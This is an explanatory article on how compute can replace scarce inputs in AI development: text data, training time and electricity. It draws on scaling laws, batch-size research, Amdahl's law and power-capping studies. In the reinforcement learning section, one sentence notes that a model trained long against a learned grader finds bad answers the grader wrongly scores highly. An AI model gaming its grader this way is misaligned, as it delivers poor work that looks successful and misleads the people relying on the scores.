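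Developers often train a smaller model on far more text than the 20-to-1 rule suggests, because the savings from running a smaller model for customers can justify the extra training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the rule minimizes only the training loss for a fixed training budget. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) gives the example of Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with as many parameters as Chinchilla and a reported 15 trillion training tokens. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, this much text is predicted to lower Chinchilla's reducible loss by 28 percent, compared with about 34 percent if the same compute had been split between more text and a larger model. Under a Leontief law that fits Chinchilla, every token after the first 1.4 trillion would have been wasted, so a profit-maximizing firm would never have paid for them.

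The Leontief approximation also affects what Hao and Merrill conclude about a firm that has run out of text. In their model, the amount of text then determines the size of the AI model, and cheaper chips only reduce the cost of training. They infer that if today's training runs are short of text, spending on them is growing faster than is profitable. Under the Chinchilla law, a larger model trained on the same text still performs better, so cheaper chips would give the firm a reason to train one. The returns diminish quickly, so their inference may well hold, but it is less clear-cut than under the Leontief approximation.

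### When text runs short

Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens and one with 10 trillion parameters would need 216 trillion. Such projections are imprecise. For a training run of 10^26 operations, Besiroglu and colleagues' fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, or 8 to 26 trillion tokens in total.

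Hao and Merrill cite Epoch AI's figure that training compute grows fivefold a year. The text needed for a compute-optimal run grows with the square root of compute, so it rises about 2.2-fold a year, or tenfold in just under three years. The web grows roughly linearly, according to Common Crawl statistics cited in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025). Demand grows so fast that the exact size of the usable stock of text matters little, since a stock ten times larger than assumed would delay the shortage by less than three years.

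Some kinds of text also run short long before the total does. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* lists languages other than English, high-quality code, mathematics and medicine as already scarce. There was a similar pattern in 2022, when Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens included only about an eighth of the available GitHub code but 3.4 passes through Wikipedia.

Measuring data in tokens also means treating all text as equally useful. In *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?*, Bilmes, Bhatt and Das (2026) tested the equivalent assumption for images. From ImageNet, a collection of labeled pictures in 1,000 classes, they built large and small training sets that a scoring function rated as good or poor, with the same number of pictures per class within each set. Small good sets beat large poor ones at every compute budget they tried. At the largest budget, 32 million pictures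 seen during training, models trained on good sets were still improving, while models trained on poor sets had begun to get worse. How much compute a dataset can usefully absorb therefore depends on what is in it. Careful selection still requires a large pool of data to choose from, however, and the result may not carry over to text unchanged.

Better algorithms can also get more capability from the same data. Cunningham and colleagues note that Ho and colleagues (2024) argue that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning it has the same effect as having more data, and that data will therefore not become a bottleneck.

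Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with other work that expects a shortage of high-quality data to hold capabilities back. In the Chinchilla law, such algorithmic progress multiplies D, the amount of training data, by a factor that grows over time. A model can therefore keep improving on the same text, but only as fast as the algorithms improve. If compute grew fivefold a year while the stock of text stayed fixed, keeping the two in balance would require algorithms to cut the text needed each year by five times the factor by which they cut the parameters needed. The substitute for text in this case is mostly research labor, along with the experiments it needs.

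### Repeating the text

The simplest way to spend compute in place of text is to train on the same text again. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) extended the Chinchilla law to cover this. In their version, which *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) restates, U unique tokens repeated R times after the first pass count as

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

fresh tokens. The constant R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value. The first few repeats are worth nearly as much as new text, and later ones are worth less and less. However many there are, D′ never exceeds (1 + R*) × U.

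Suppose R* is 15. Four passes over a quarter of Chinchilla's text then count as 1.3 trillion fresh tokens, almost the full 1.4 trillion. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, matching Chinchilla's loss this way takes about 8 percent more compute than Chinchilla used, while a single pass over the same text takes 3.7 times as much compute as Chinchilla. This calculation leaves out a similar discount that Muennighoff and colleagues apply to surplus parameters. Repeating the text a few times therefore makes up for missing text with far less extra compute than enlarging the model does. Taken literally, the formula would also lower the minimum amount of text that could ever match Chinchilla's loss from 188 billion tokens to about 12 billion.

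*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that the loss eventually rises as data is repeated, rather than leveling off as the formula predicts. This happened with both general text and small specialized datasets, and the paper notes that Kim and colleagues (2025) observed the same. The cause is overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

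*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) measured the harm from repeating data by fitting the Chinchilla law to single-pass runs and using it to predict the losses of multi-pass runs as if every repeated token were fresh. The gap between predicted and actual loss grew as a power of the number of repeats with an exponent above 1, so each further pass did more harm than the one before. Repeated tokens still help the model learn, but the benefit of each pass shrinks as the harm grows, until the two cancel out. Extra passes beyond that point are worth nothing, since a developer who sees the loss rising will stop. This is a harder limit than the CES ceiling, because output keeps rising toward that ceiling, whereas here the gains end after a finite number of passes.

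That point may depend on the size of the dataset. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) analyzes linear regression, a setting simple enough for proofs, to find how many times larger a dataset would have to be for a single pass to match many passes over the original. As the number of passes increases, this ratio levels off at a value that grows with the logarithm of the original dataset's size. If something similar holds for language models, a constant R* underestimates the value of repeating very large collections of text and overestimates it for small ones, including the specialized collections that developers often most want to repeat.

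Specialized data matters most in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model for a particular task. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, ran fine-tuning experiments and estimated a production function with data, training steps and model size as separate inputs. Separating steps from data accounts for repeated training on the same examples, which the Chinchilla law does not. They report predictable but diminishing returns to each input, so going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good accuracy. At the compute-optimal point, the Chinchilla law implies an output elasticity of αβ/(α + β) for both text and parameters. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, 1 percent more of either lowers the reducible loss by about 0.18 percent.

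### Getting more out of each pass

If overfitting is what stops repetition from working, preventing it, for example by varying the data, should make more passes worthwhile. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) trained models of the forces between atoms for over 100 passes on the same data. Progress followed a power law at first and then broke down. When the researchers used data augmentation, altering the examples from pass to pass, the models returned to the power law they would have followed with fresh data. This works because physics provides rules for altering the examples. If a molecule is rotated, the forces rotate with it. Knowledge of such rules can therefore substitute for new data, but some fields have less of it than others. Text, for example, has few transformations that are guaranteed to preserve its meaning.

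Diffusion language models achieve something similar for text. They learn to fill in words hidden at random, so each pass over a sentence gives them a different prediction task, whereas an ordinary model always predicts the next word from the ones before it. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* finds that diffusion models outperform ordinary ones when text is the scarce input.

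In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim and colleagues study how a developer should train on a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They use heavier regularization and ensembles. Regularization penalizes large parameter values, which makes memorizing harder and lets a larger model train on the same text without overfitting. An ensemble is a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Its loss can't be higher than the average loss of its members, because the errors that differ between members partly cancel.

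In the simplest case, where the models' errors are independent and measured as squared error, an ensemble of K models reduces the part of the error that varies between them to 1/K. Ten models remove 90 percent of that part, and a hundred remove 99 percent. Errors that all the models share remain, including those caused by information missing from the training text. An ensemble of ten also takes ten times as much compute to run as a single member, unless the developer trains one model to imitate it.

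All these methods extract more from existing text without adding information to it. They move the limit, perhaps a long way, but for a given text there is still a minimum loss that no method can go below.

### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is text that a model writes to train itself or another model, so developers can use compute to produce more training tokens. Under the approximations that Hao and Merrill use, writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on one takes 6. If the model that writes the text is the same size as the model that trains on it, writing adds only a third to the training compute. Even if the developer discards nine of every ten tokens written, the total is 26 operations per parameter for each token kept, a little over four times the compute needed to train on a token of human text. If synthetic tokens were as good as human ones, compute could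 replace human text at a fixed rate, without limit.

Model-generated text can replace human text only if it differs in some useful way from what the learner would have written. If a model trains on its own unfiltered output, the average gradient is exactly zero, because the output already follows the model's predictions. The text may come from a stronger model, in which case the learner benefits from data and compute that someone has already used, but this method can't help whoever trains the strongest model. It may restate scarce human text in a form that is easier to learn from, which resembles repetition and data augmentation and presumably has similar limits. Or the developer may keep only the output that passes some test. The new information then comes from the test, so how far compute can replace human text depends on the test's quality.

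### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning goes furthest in using compute to produce training data. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. No human has to write out a solution, so compute generates most of the training signal. But the tasks are also data, and people or software must supply both the tasks and the grades.

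The grades carry little information. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, each grade carries about 0.01 bits on average, and the developer has to run about a thousand attempts to see one success. If it always succeeds, the grade carries no information. So each task is useful only while the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. As the model improves, it uses up its tasks as it would use up text, and more compute on the same set of tasks eventually adds nothing.

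How well compute substitutes for data here depends on whether a computer can do the grading. In programming and formal mathematics, it can run the tests or check the proof. Grading then takes a little more compute, and the remaining bottleneck is new problems of the right difficulty, some of which a model can write. In medicine or law, an expert may have to read each answer, so a developer who avoids a shortage of text can face a shortage of experts instead. If an attempt uses $1 of compute and the expert charges $50 to grade it, making compute free would lower the cost of a graded attempt only from $51 to $50.

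A laboratory can train a model to grade in the expert's place, which again turns compute into training signal. But a model trained against this grader for long enough tends to find bad answers that the grader mistakenly scores highly. Correcting the grader's mistakes takes fresh judgments from experts, though probably far fewer than grading every answer would. For research tasks whose outcome takes months to observe, such as whether a new drug works, neither experts nor a trained grader can supply reliable grades quickly, so time is the scarce input.

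## Time and compute

A developer who is short of time can use more processors, but they speed up only the work that can be split among them. How far compute can replace time therefore depends on how much of the work must be done in order, in training a model, running it and doing the research behind it.

### Amdahl's law

Take a job that keeps one processor busy for a day, and let s be the share of the day that goes to serial work, meaning steps that must follow one another. N processors can divide the rest among themselves. The job then takes s + (1 − s)/N days, so its speed in jobs per day is

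speed = 1 / [s + (1 − s)/N]

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967, and the formula is now called Amdahl's law. If serial work takes 5 percent of a job's time on one processor, 19 processors make the job 10 times as fast and 171 make it 18 times as fast, but no number of processors can make it more than 20 times as fast.

The formula is a CES function. To see this, suppose the developer could also buy a faster processor for the serial part, and let K be its speed relative to the current one:

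speed = [s × K^(−1) + (1 − s) × N^(−1)]^(−1)

Here ρ = −1, so σ = 1/2, and the share parameter a is s. With K fixed at 1, the ceiling a^(1/ρ) is 1/s, which gives the 20 in the example. The exponent is −1 because the durations of the two parts add up. If the parts could overlap completely, the slower one would set the total time, and the function would be Leontief.

The same form appears wherever the resources used by two necessary parts add up. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to a model that depends on two algorithms, whose efficiencies A₁ and A₂ determine overall efficiency A through 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. If both algorithms use equal amounts of compute today and AI systems can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a growth spurt.

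Amdahl's law assumes the job stays the same size. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on larger jobs, in which the parallel part has grown more than the serial part. In the example, 1,000 processors finish the original job only 19.6 times as fast. But if the serial part doesn't grow, they can finish a job with 1,000 times as much parallel work in one day. Training runs fall between these two cases, because larger runs have more parallel work but also more sequential steps.

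### The critical batch size

Training changes a model's parameters in a sequence of steps. At each step, the chips use a batch of examples to compute the gradient, which is the direction in which to change the parameters. Chips can process different examples at the same time, but each step has to start from the parameters that the previous step produced. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, which allows a bigger change per step, but further examples add little once the gradient is almost exact.

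McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out what this implies for the trade between time and compute. The progress from one step with batch size B is the largest possible progress divided by 1 + Bn/B. Bn is the noise scale, which measures how much the gradient varies between examples compared with its average size. If the noise scale stayed constant throughout training, the run would need

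S = Smin × (1 + Bn/B)

steps, where Smin is the number it would need with perfectly accurate gradients. Multiplying by B gives the number of examples processed, E = Emin × (1 + B/Bn), where Emin = Smin × Bn is the number needed with very small batches. Therefore S/Smin − 1 equals Bn/B, and E/Emin − 1 equals B/Bn. Their product is

(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

Multiplying out the brackets and dividing by SE/(Smin × Emin) turns this into

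Smin/S + Emin/E = 1

This tradeoff curve between training steps and examples is an isoquant of a CES function with ρ = −1, so the elasticity of substitution σ between them is again 1/2. Steps take time and examples take compute, so replacing time with compute is harder than replacing text with a larger model, for which σ is about 0.75 under the Chinchilla law.

The ratio Emin/Smin is the critical batch size. The table shows what other batch sizes cost.

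| Batch size, relative to critical | Steps, relative to minimum | Examples, relative to minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

At the critical batch size, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and processes twice the minimum number of examples. Unlimited compute could at most halve the number of steps. Getting within 10 percent of the minimum number of steps requires processing 11 times the minimum number of examples.

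McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks, including image recognition and video games. The largest useful batch ranged from tens of thousands of examples for ImageNet to millions for the game Dota 2, and the noise scale predicted it to within about a factor of ten.

### Larger training runs can use larger batches

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, measured the critical batch size for language models of different sizes and found that it grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens and hardly depends on model size. A run with a hundred times the data would therefore need only about ten times the steps, rather than the hundred times it would need if the critical batch size were constant. Zhang and colleagues (2024) had found nearly the same exponent, 0.47, with a different training method. They defined the critical batch as the one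 that needs 20 percent more tokens than the minimum, instead of twice the minimum, which changes the size of the critical batch but not the exponent.

The critical batch size also changes during a training run. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (*Critical Batch Size Revisited*, 2025) continued training saved checkpoints of the OLMo language models for 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes, to find the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss. That batch size started near zero, rose quickly and leveled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or about 17 million tokens, for both a 1-billion-parameter and a 7-billion-parameter model. The noise scale, which the 2018 method uses to predict the critical batch size, underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. The method therefore seems unreliable for these models, even if the shape of the trade-off is right.

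This pattern lets a developer save time by starting with small batches and enlarging them later. Merrill and colleagues trained the smaller model this way in 43 percent fewer steps and reached a slightly lower final loss. But the leveling off is hard to reconcile with steady square-root growth, and they leave open whether the two findings agree. If the leveling off persists in much longer runs, the number of steps will eventually grow in proportion to the data.

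The 2018 relation fails for small batches. It implies that a batch of one example uses data most efficiently, but in practice very small batches make the result worse. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a now common schedule that keeps the size of the updates constant for most of training. Small batches needed fewer tokens than large ones to reach a moderate loss, but more to reach a low loss. Enlarging a batch that is below the best size therefore saves both time and compute. For batches well above that size, the paper's formula is still a hyperbola with a minimum number of steps, so there is still a limit on how far compute can replace time, although σ may not be exactly 1/2.

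*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) splits the Chinchilla law's penalty for limited data into one for batch size and one for the number of steps. Fitted to 246 combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps, the modified law implies that the best batch size grows as the 0.57 power of the number of tokens. Bergsma and colleagues put the exponent at only about 0.4. Batch sizes within a roughly fourfold range waste at most 5 percent of compute, so developers can tolerate some error.

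Larger departures from the best batch size quickly require many more tokens. Under the exponents implied by Schaipp's fit, a run at its best batch size could take a tenth of the steps if it processed about four times as many tokens, or a twentieth if it processed about 17 times as many. These figures are rough, because the law predicts losses poorly at the extremes and its parameters differ between datasets.

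*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that the number of training steps is a more fundamental limit than the amount of unique text. When a model sees each token once and the batch size is fixed, text and steps grow together, so experiments that vary only the amount of text cannot separate their effects. If the argument is right, a developer with too little text could do better by taking more steps on it, though training would take longer. Schaipp's law partly supports this view, but it includes a penalty for small batches as well as for too few steps.

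Better algorithms, including better optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into parameter changes), can also reduce the number of steps. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) finds that Muon, a newer optimizer, needs fewer tokens than the standard one, Adam, and that this relative saving does not shrink as batches grow, even past the critical size. Research labor that finds such methods therefore partly substitutes for time.

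### How short a step can be

Taking fewer steps saves time only if each step doesn't take longer. When chips split a batch, each computes a gradient for its own examples, and then every chip needs the average of those gradients. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, show that each chip has to receive about two numbers per parameter at every step, however many chips take part. But each chip's share of the arithmetic shrinks as the developer adds chips, so beyond some point the chips spend most of their time exchanging numbers.

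Developers can also split the model itself across chips, which eases this problem. But each layer needs the output of the layer before it, and every exchange between chips has some delay, known as latency. These delays add up across the layers, and adding chips does not shorten the total.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated how large a run can get within three months under these constraints. Above about 10^28 operations, chips spend significantly more time idle, and above about 10^31 the run becomes infeasible. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts these limits at 2 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^31. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph published their paper in November 2024, 10^28 was about a hundred times the largest run so far, and they expected developers to reach that size in about three years at the growth rate of the time. They thought that better connections between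 chips might allow runs at most a hundred times larger.

A simplified calculation shows why batch size matters so much. Suppose each step takes at least a tenth of a second and the batch is 100 million tokens. Three months then allow about 79 million steps, or 7.9 × 10^15 tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest compute-optimal run takes about 2 × 10^31 operations. These inputs are invented, but at any fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, so doubling the batch size or halving the time per step quadruples the largest possible run.

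The effect is even stronger if the usable batch size grows with the square root of the data. Doubling the number of steps then quadruples the data and raises compute sixteenfold. In practice the gain would be smaller, because larger models usually have more layers and take longer per step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph see larger batches and wider, shallower models as the main ways past the limit, though both may be hard to achieve.

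These limits are of the same order as the data limit. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* estimates that the data available by 2030 would allow training runs of between 6 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^32 operations. On these figures, before data ran out, communication would begin to leave chips idle and latency could stop training runs from growing.

Even well below these limits, a shortage of time affects how large a model a developer should train and how much text to use. Bergsma and colleagues compared different ways of reaching the same loss, from a model of 150 million parameters trained on 600 tokens per parameter to one of 2.1 billion trained on 2 tokens per parameter. If training time is proportional to total compute divided by batch size, a developer in a hurry should train a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal, because the additional text permits larger batches.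 If chips could instead process the whole model in parallel, so that time depended only on the number of steps, a larger model trained on less text would be faster.

### Longer reasoning and more attempts

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. More chips can run more copies of the model, but they can speed up a single copy only to a limited extent. At 100 tokens a second, a chain of reasoning a million tokens long takes almost three hours.

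Running many attempts in parallel takes no longer than running one. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1 percent, 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and 459 give a 99 percent chance. In Brown, Juravsky and colleagues' *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an open model solved 15.9 percent of a set of software problems with one attempt per problem and 56 percent with 250.

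These gains require a way to recognize the right answer, such as software tests. Without such a test, accuracy stopped improving after several hundred attempts when the answer was chosen by majority vote or by a trained scoring model. Parallel attempts also don't help with problems the model never solves.

Checking intermediate steps makes parallel attempts much more efficient. Suppose a task has ten steps in sequence and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds about once in a thousand times, so a 92 percent chance of at least one success takes about 2,650 attempts, or 26,500 steps. If a program can check each step, running seven parallel tries at every step gives the same chance with only 70 steps in total. The ten steps must happen one after another in both cases, so checking saves a lot of compute but no time.

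### Training compute and inference compute

Longer reasoning and repeated attempts can also make up for less training. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, reviewed several techniques and found that developers could often cut training compute roughly tenfold by using ten or more times as much inference compute. Snell and colleagues (2024) found that, at equal total compute, a small model given more inference compute could outperform a model 14 times as large on mathematics problems that the small model sometimes solved. On the hardest problems, additional training was more effective.

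If a tenfold cut in training compute T always required ten times the inference compute I per question to keep performance the same, performance would depend only on the product T × I. This is a Cobb–Douglas function with equal output elasticities, so σ = 1. For a model that answers Q questions, the total compute needed for a given performance, T + Q × I, is lowest when training and inference use equal amounts, as implied by the earlier rule that spending shares match output elasticities.

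Suppose training takes 10^26 operations, each answer takes 10^14, and a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs ten times as much per answer to perform equally well. With a trillion questions, training and inference initially use the same amount of compute, and cutting training tenfold would raise the total about fivefold. With only a million questions, the same cut would reduce the total by almost 90 percent. A laboratory that wants answers to a few hard research questions therefore has much more reason to substitute inference compute for training compute than a company serving the public does.

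Inference compute can replace training compute at this rate only over a limited range. With too little training, a model's chance of solving a hard problem can be so low that no realistic number of attempts makes up for it. Beyond that range, the elasticity of substitution (σ) falls below 1. Replacing training with longer reasoning also makes every answer take longer.

### Adding researchers to save time

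In Whitfill and Wu's equation, the rate of improvement is proportional to R^λ, where R is research input (compute and labor combined). If R stays constant, the time needed for a given improvement is proportional to R^(−λ). If λ = 0.5, about the value in the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model of AI progress, halving the time requires four times the research input. That input is used for half as long, so the total used doubles.

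Past growth does not determine how large this penalty is. Cunningham and colleagues show that when algorithmic efficiency and research input both grow steadily, the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research input equals λ/(1 − φ), where φ describes how past progress affects further progress. If the two rates are equal, λ could be 1 and φ could be 0, or both could be 0.5. If research input then suddenly rose a hundredfold, progress would at first be a hundred times as fast in the first case but only ten times as fast in the second.

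The equation also implies that R^λ multiplied by time is constant for a given improvement. This is a Cobb–Douglas relationship, so enough research input could make the time arbitrarily short. With λ = 0.5, a millionfold increase in R would at first produce a year's progress in under nine hours, even though many experiments take longer than that to run. Ho and Whitfill (2025) object that no amount of research effort could produce unlimited progress in five minutes, because researchers have to wait for experiments and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

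They report an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which existing software quality and research input combine in a CES function with ρ below zero. Using algorithmic efficiency A as the measure of software quality, a simple version is

rate of improvement = g × [aA^ρ + (1 − a)R^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where A and R are multiples of their current values and g is the current growth rate of A. However large R becomes, the rate cannot exceed g × a^(1/ρ) × A. A sudden flood of research effort can therefore raise the percentage growth rate of A only by a factor of a^(1/ρ).

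Suppose A currently triples every year and a = 1/2. At ρ = −1, unlimited research input could at most double the growth rate, so A would rise ninefold a year. At ρ = −0.2, it could raise the growth rate up to 32-fold, and A would triple about every 11 days. Ho and Whitfill note that this model is harder to estimate than the older one. The most informative evidence would come from a period in which research input rose much faster than software quality.

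## Energy and chips

A developer who buys more chips to save time also needs the electricity to run them. In a finished data center whose chips run at full speed, chips and electricity cannot replace each other. Whichever supports less computation determines the output, as in a Leontief production function.

Nvidia's H100 was the leading AI chip when Epoch AI calculated its power needs in 2024. The chip draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the supporting hardware, cooling and power conversion brings the total to 1,700 watts. The 16,000 H100s that trained Meta's Llama 3.1 405B therefore needed 27 megawatts (MW). The same calculation works for newer chips, using their own wattages.

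A site with 100 MW can run about 58,800 of these chips. If it has 50,000, it uses 85 MW, and the other 15 MW goes unused. If it has 80,000, about 21,200 sit idle, and at roughly $30,000 each, those chips cost over $600 million.

### Running more chips at lower speed

The owner could instead run all 80,000 chips more slowly. A chip's power use is proportional to its clock speed times the square of its voltage, and a slower clock needs less voltage. As *GreenLLM* (2025) explains, voltage changes roughly in proportion to clock speed, so power is approximately proportional to the cube of clock speed. If n chips share power P and each uses c × f³ at clock speed f, then

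f = [P/(c × n)]^(1/3)

Computation is proportional to n × f, which gives

computation ∝ n^(2/3) × P^(1/3)

This is a Cobb–Douglas function, so σ = 1. The output elasticity is two thirds for chips and one third for power. Halving the power lowers computation by only 21 percent, and 41 percent more chips would make up for the loss. On the 100 MW site, running all 80,000 chips slowly would yield 23 percent more computation than leaving 21,200 of them off.

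That calculation assumes that all power use falls with the cube of clock speed, but chips leak some current at any speed, and memory and networking equipment also need power. If 1,000 of the 1,700 watts are fixed for every chip in use, 80,000 chips take 80 MW before they compute anything. That leaves 250 watts for each chip and cuts clock speed to 71 percent, so the site would produce slightly less than if the owner had left 21,200 chips off. Running about 66,700 chips at 89 percent of full speed would be best, but would gain only 1.3 percent. A real site lies somewhere between the two cases, because cooling and power conversion use less power when the chips do.

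A chip draws some power regardless of its clock speed, and a very slow chip spreads that fixed power over little computation. Energy per operation is therefore lowest at an intermediate speed rather than the slowest one. *GreenLLM* found U-shaped curves of energy against clock speed for an A100, an older Nvidia chip, running a 14-billion-parameter model.

Voltage also has a minimum. Once a chip reaches it, slowing the clock further no longer saves energy per operation, so adding chips can't make up for a shortage of power. A chip already at its maximum clock speed can't use more power productively. Chips and power can therefore replace each other only between these two limits, and σ is zero outside them.

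Operators can also set a power cap, a limit on how many watts each chip may draw. According to the review *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), lowering the cap on A100s from 250 to 175 watts cut the energy used for inference by 23 percent, and a 150-watt cap cut it by about a third. If the chips drew as much power as the caps allowed, the cube law would predict similar savings of 21 and 29 percent. In another experiment in the review, capping reduced the energy use of LLaMA-65B, an older Meta model, by 22 to 24 percent and its performance by 5 to 8 percent.

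The cube law can also be badly wrong. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) tested power caps on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips while a model worked on one reasoning request at a time. Throughput was about 48 tokens a second at every cap from 600 to 400 watts. At 300 watts it fell by a factor of 3.1, whereas the cube law predicts a loss of about 10 percent. The system also used 2.5 times as much energy per token as at 400 watts. When four requests arrived every second, however, the 300-watt cap gave the lowest energy per token.

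The higher caps did little because the chips drew only about 420 watts without them. When a model generates text, its chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so a slower clock hardly delays them. By default, chips run at the highest clock speed that power and temperature allow, according to *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026). *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) found that fixing the clock at a lower speed saved up to 32 percent of the energy used to generate text while reducing throughput by less than 1 percent. This saving comes from removing waste, so an operator needs no extra chips to compensate, but can make it only once.

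Reading the user's prompt involves much more arithmetic per number fetched from memory than generating text does, so lowering the clock speed slows it more. *PowerSlider* (2026) points out that putting the same power cap on every chip therefore slows prompt reading to save power that could have been saved during text generation with little loss of speed. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) suggests capping each rack's total power instead, so that one chip can use power that another leaves unused. Training is also heavy in arithmetic, so it should behave more like prompt reading.

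Results for individual chips may not carry over to whole sites. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) found noticeable differences between chips of the same type at different power caps, and cautions that a cap on the whole server would have given different results. A server cap would also have to cover the fixed power of the other components, and that fixed power nearly eliminated the gain in the 80,000-chip example.

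### More computation from each joule

New chips offer a slower way to save power. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled data on 500 systems and found that the leading systems' performance per watt grew by a factor of 1.34 a year between 2019 and 2025 (90 percent confidence interval 1.25 to 1.43). Almost all of the gain came from better chips. Improvements in cooling and power conversion contributed less than 5 percent a year because there was little waste left to remove. The figures compare theoretical peak performance with peak power, so efficiency in actual use may have grown at a different rate.

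Over the same period, the performance of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year and their power needs doubled every year. With a fixed power supply, efficiency gains alone would take about three years to raise performance 2.5-fold. Those gains also require replacing old chips, so saving power this way still requires a steady supply of new ones.

Less precise arithmetic also saves energy. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Epoch AI expected training to move to 8-bit numbers by 2030, which would roughly double the computation from each joule. But developers can't repeat this step many times, because they soon run out of bits to remove.

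Better algorithms reduce the energy and compute needed for a given capability by the same proportion. At Gundlach and colleagues' rates of algorithmic progress, combined with the 1.34-fold annual improvement in hardware, effective compute per joule would grow 3.4-fold a year at the largest scale and 2-fold at small scale. A developer whose fixed power supply keeps its training runs from growing might get only the 2-fold growth.

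### Energy in the wider economy

Economists find a similar contrast between the short and the long run. In *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) studied fossil fuel use in American production after the Second World War. They combined capital and labor in a Cobb–Douglas function, then combined the result with energy in a CES function, and concluded that σ between energy and the other inputs is very low in the short run.

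The working-paper version, Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), gives annual estimates for σ of 0.054 and 0.005 from two statistical methods. The estimates are this low because energy's share of output moved almost in step with its price. When σ is close to zero, firms use nearly as much energy after its price doubles as before, so their spending on it nearly doubles.

In the long run, firms responded with new technology. With σ set at 0.02, the working paper finds that energy-saving technology improved by 0.1 percent a year before the first oil shock in 1973 and by 2.54 percent a year afterwards. Technology that saves capital and labor improved more slowly when energy-saving technology sped up, which suggests that research shifted from one to the other. The model projects that fossil energy's share of output will settle at around 7 percent, but that it would approach 100 percent without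 research into saving energy. As in Jones's model, searching for new methods makes substitution much easier than it is with existing ones.

A later study of American data, Känzig and Williamson's *Unraveling the drivers of energy-saving technical change*, puts the elasticity within a quarter at 0.026. Scarcity encourages energy-saving research, but the paper attributes only about a third of the variation in energy-saving technology to energy price shocks, even after eight years. It attributes most of the rest to efficiency gains unrelated to prices, which it links partly to government programs.

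These estimates cover fossil fuels across a whole economy, so none of them gives σ for a data center. Efficiency also improves much faster in AI, by roughly a third a year compared with 2.54 percent. Epoch AI found that chips used for AI training had already been gaining about 28 percent a year in efficiency since 2010, so the faster pace in AI doesn't show that chip designers respond strongly to a shortage of power.

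### Why a cheap input can stop output

At full load, an H100 with its supporting equipment uses about 14,900 kilowatt-hours a year. At 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, which Epoch AI gives as the usual price for data centers, the electricity costs about $1,300 a year. If the chip lasts four years, electricity makes up 15 percent of the combined cost of chip and power.

The rule that spending shares equal output elasticities then suggests that 1 percent less power reduces computation by only 0.15 percent. But as σ approaches zero, the rule holds only for smaller and smaller changes. The table shows how much computation the developer loses if power falls and the number of chips stays the same.

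| σ | Loss if power falls by 10 percent | Loss if power falls by half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 percent | 10 percent |
| 0.5 | 1.6 percent | 13 percent |
| 0.02 | 6.5 percent | 48 percent |
| 0 | 10 percent | 50 percent |

Power is a small share of cost because its price is low, so that share is a poor measure of how easily chips can replace it. A developer with idle chips would pay much more for power. Suppose a chip's computation is worth exactly what it normally costs, $7,500 a year for hardware and $1,300 for electricity. Since the developer has already paid for the hardware, running the chip is worthwhile at any electricity price up to 59 cents per kilowatt-hour, almost seven times the usual price. A developer might also pay little for electricity under an existing contract and still be unable to get another megawatt.

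### How hard power is to get
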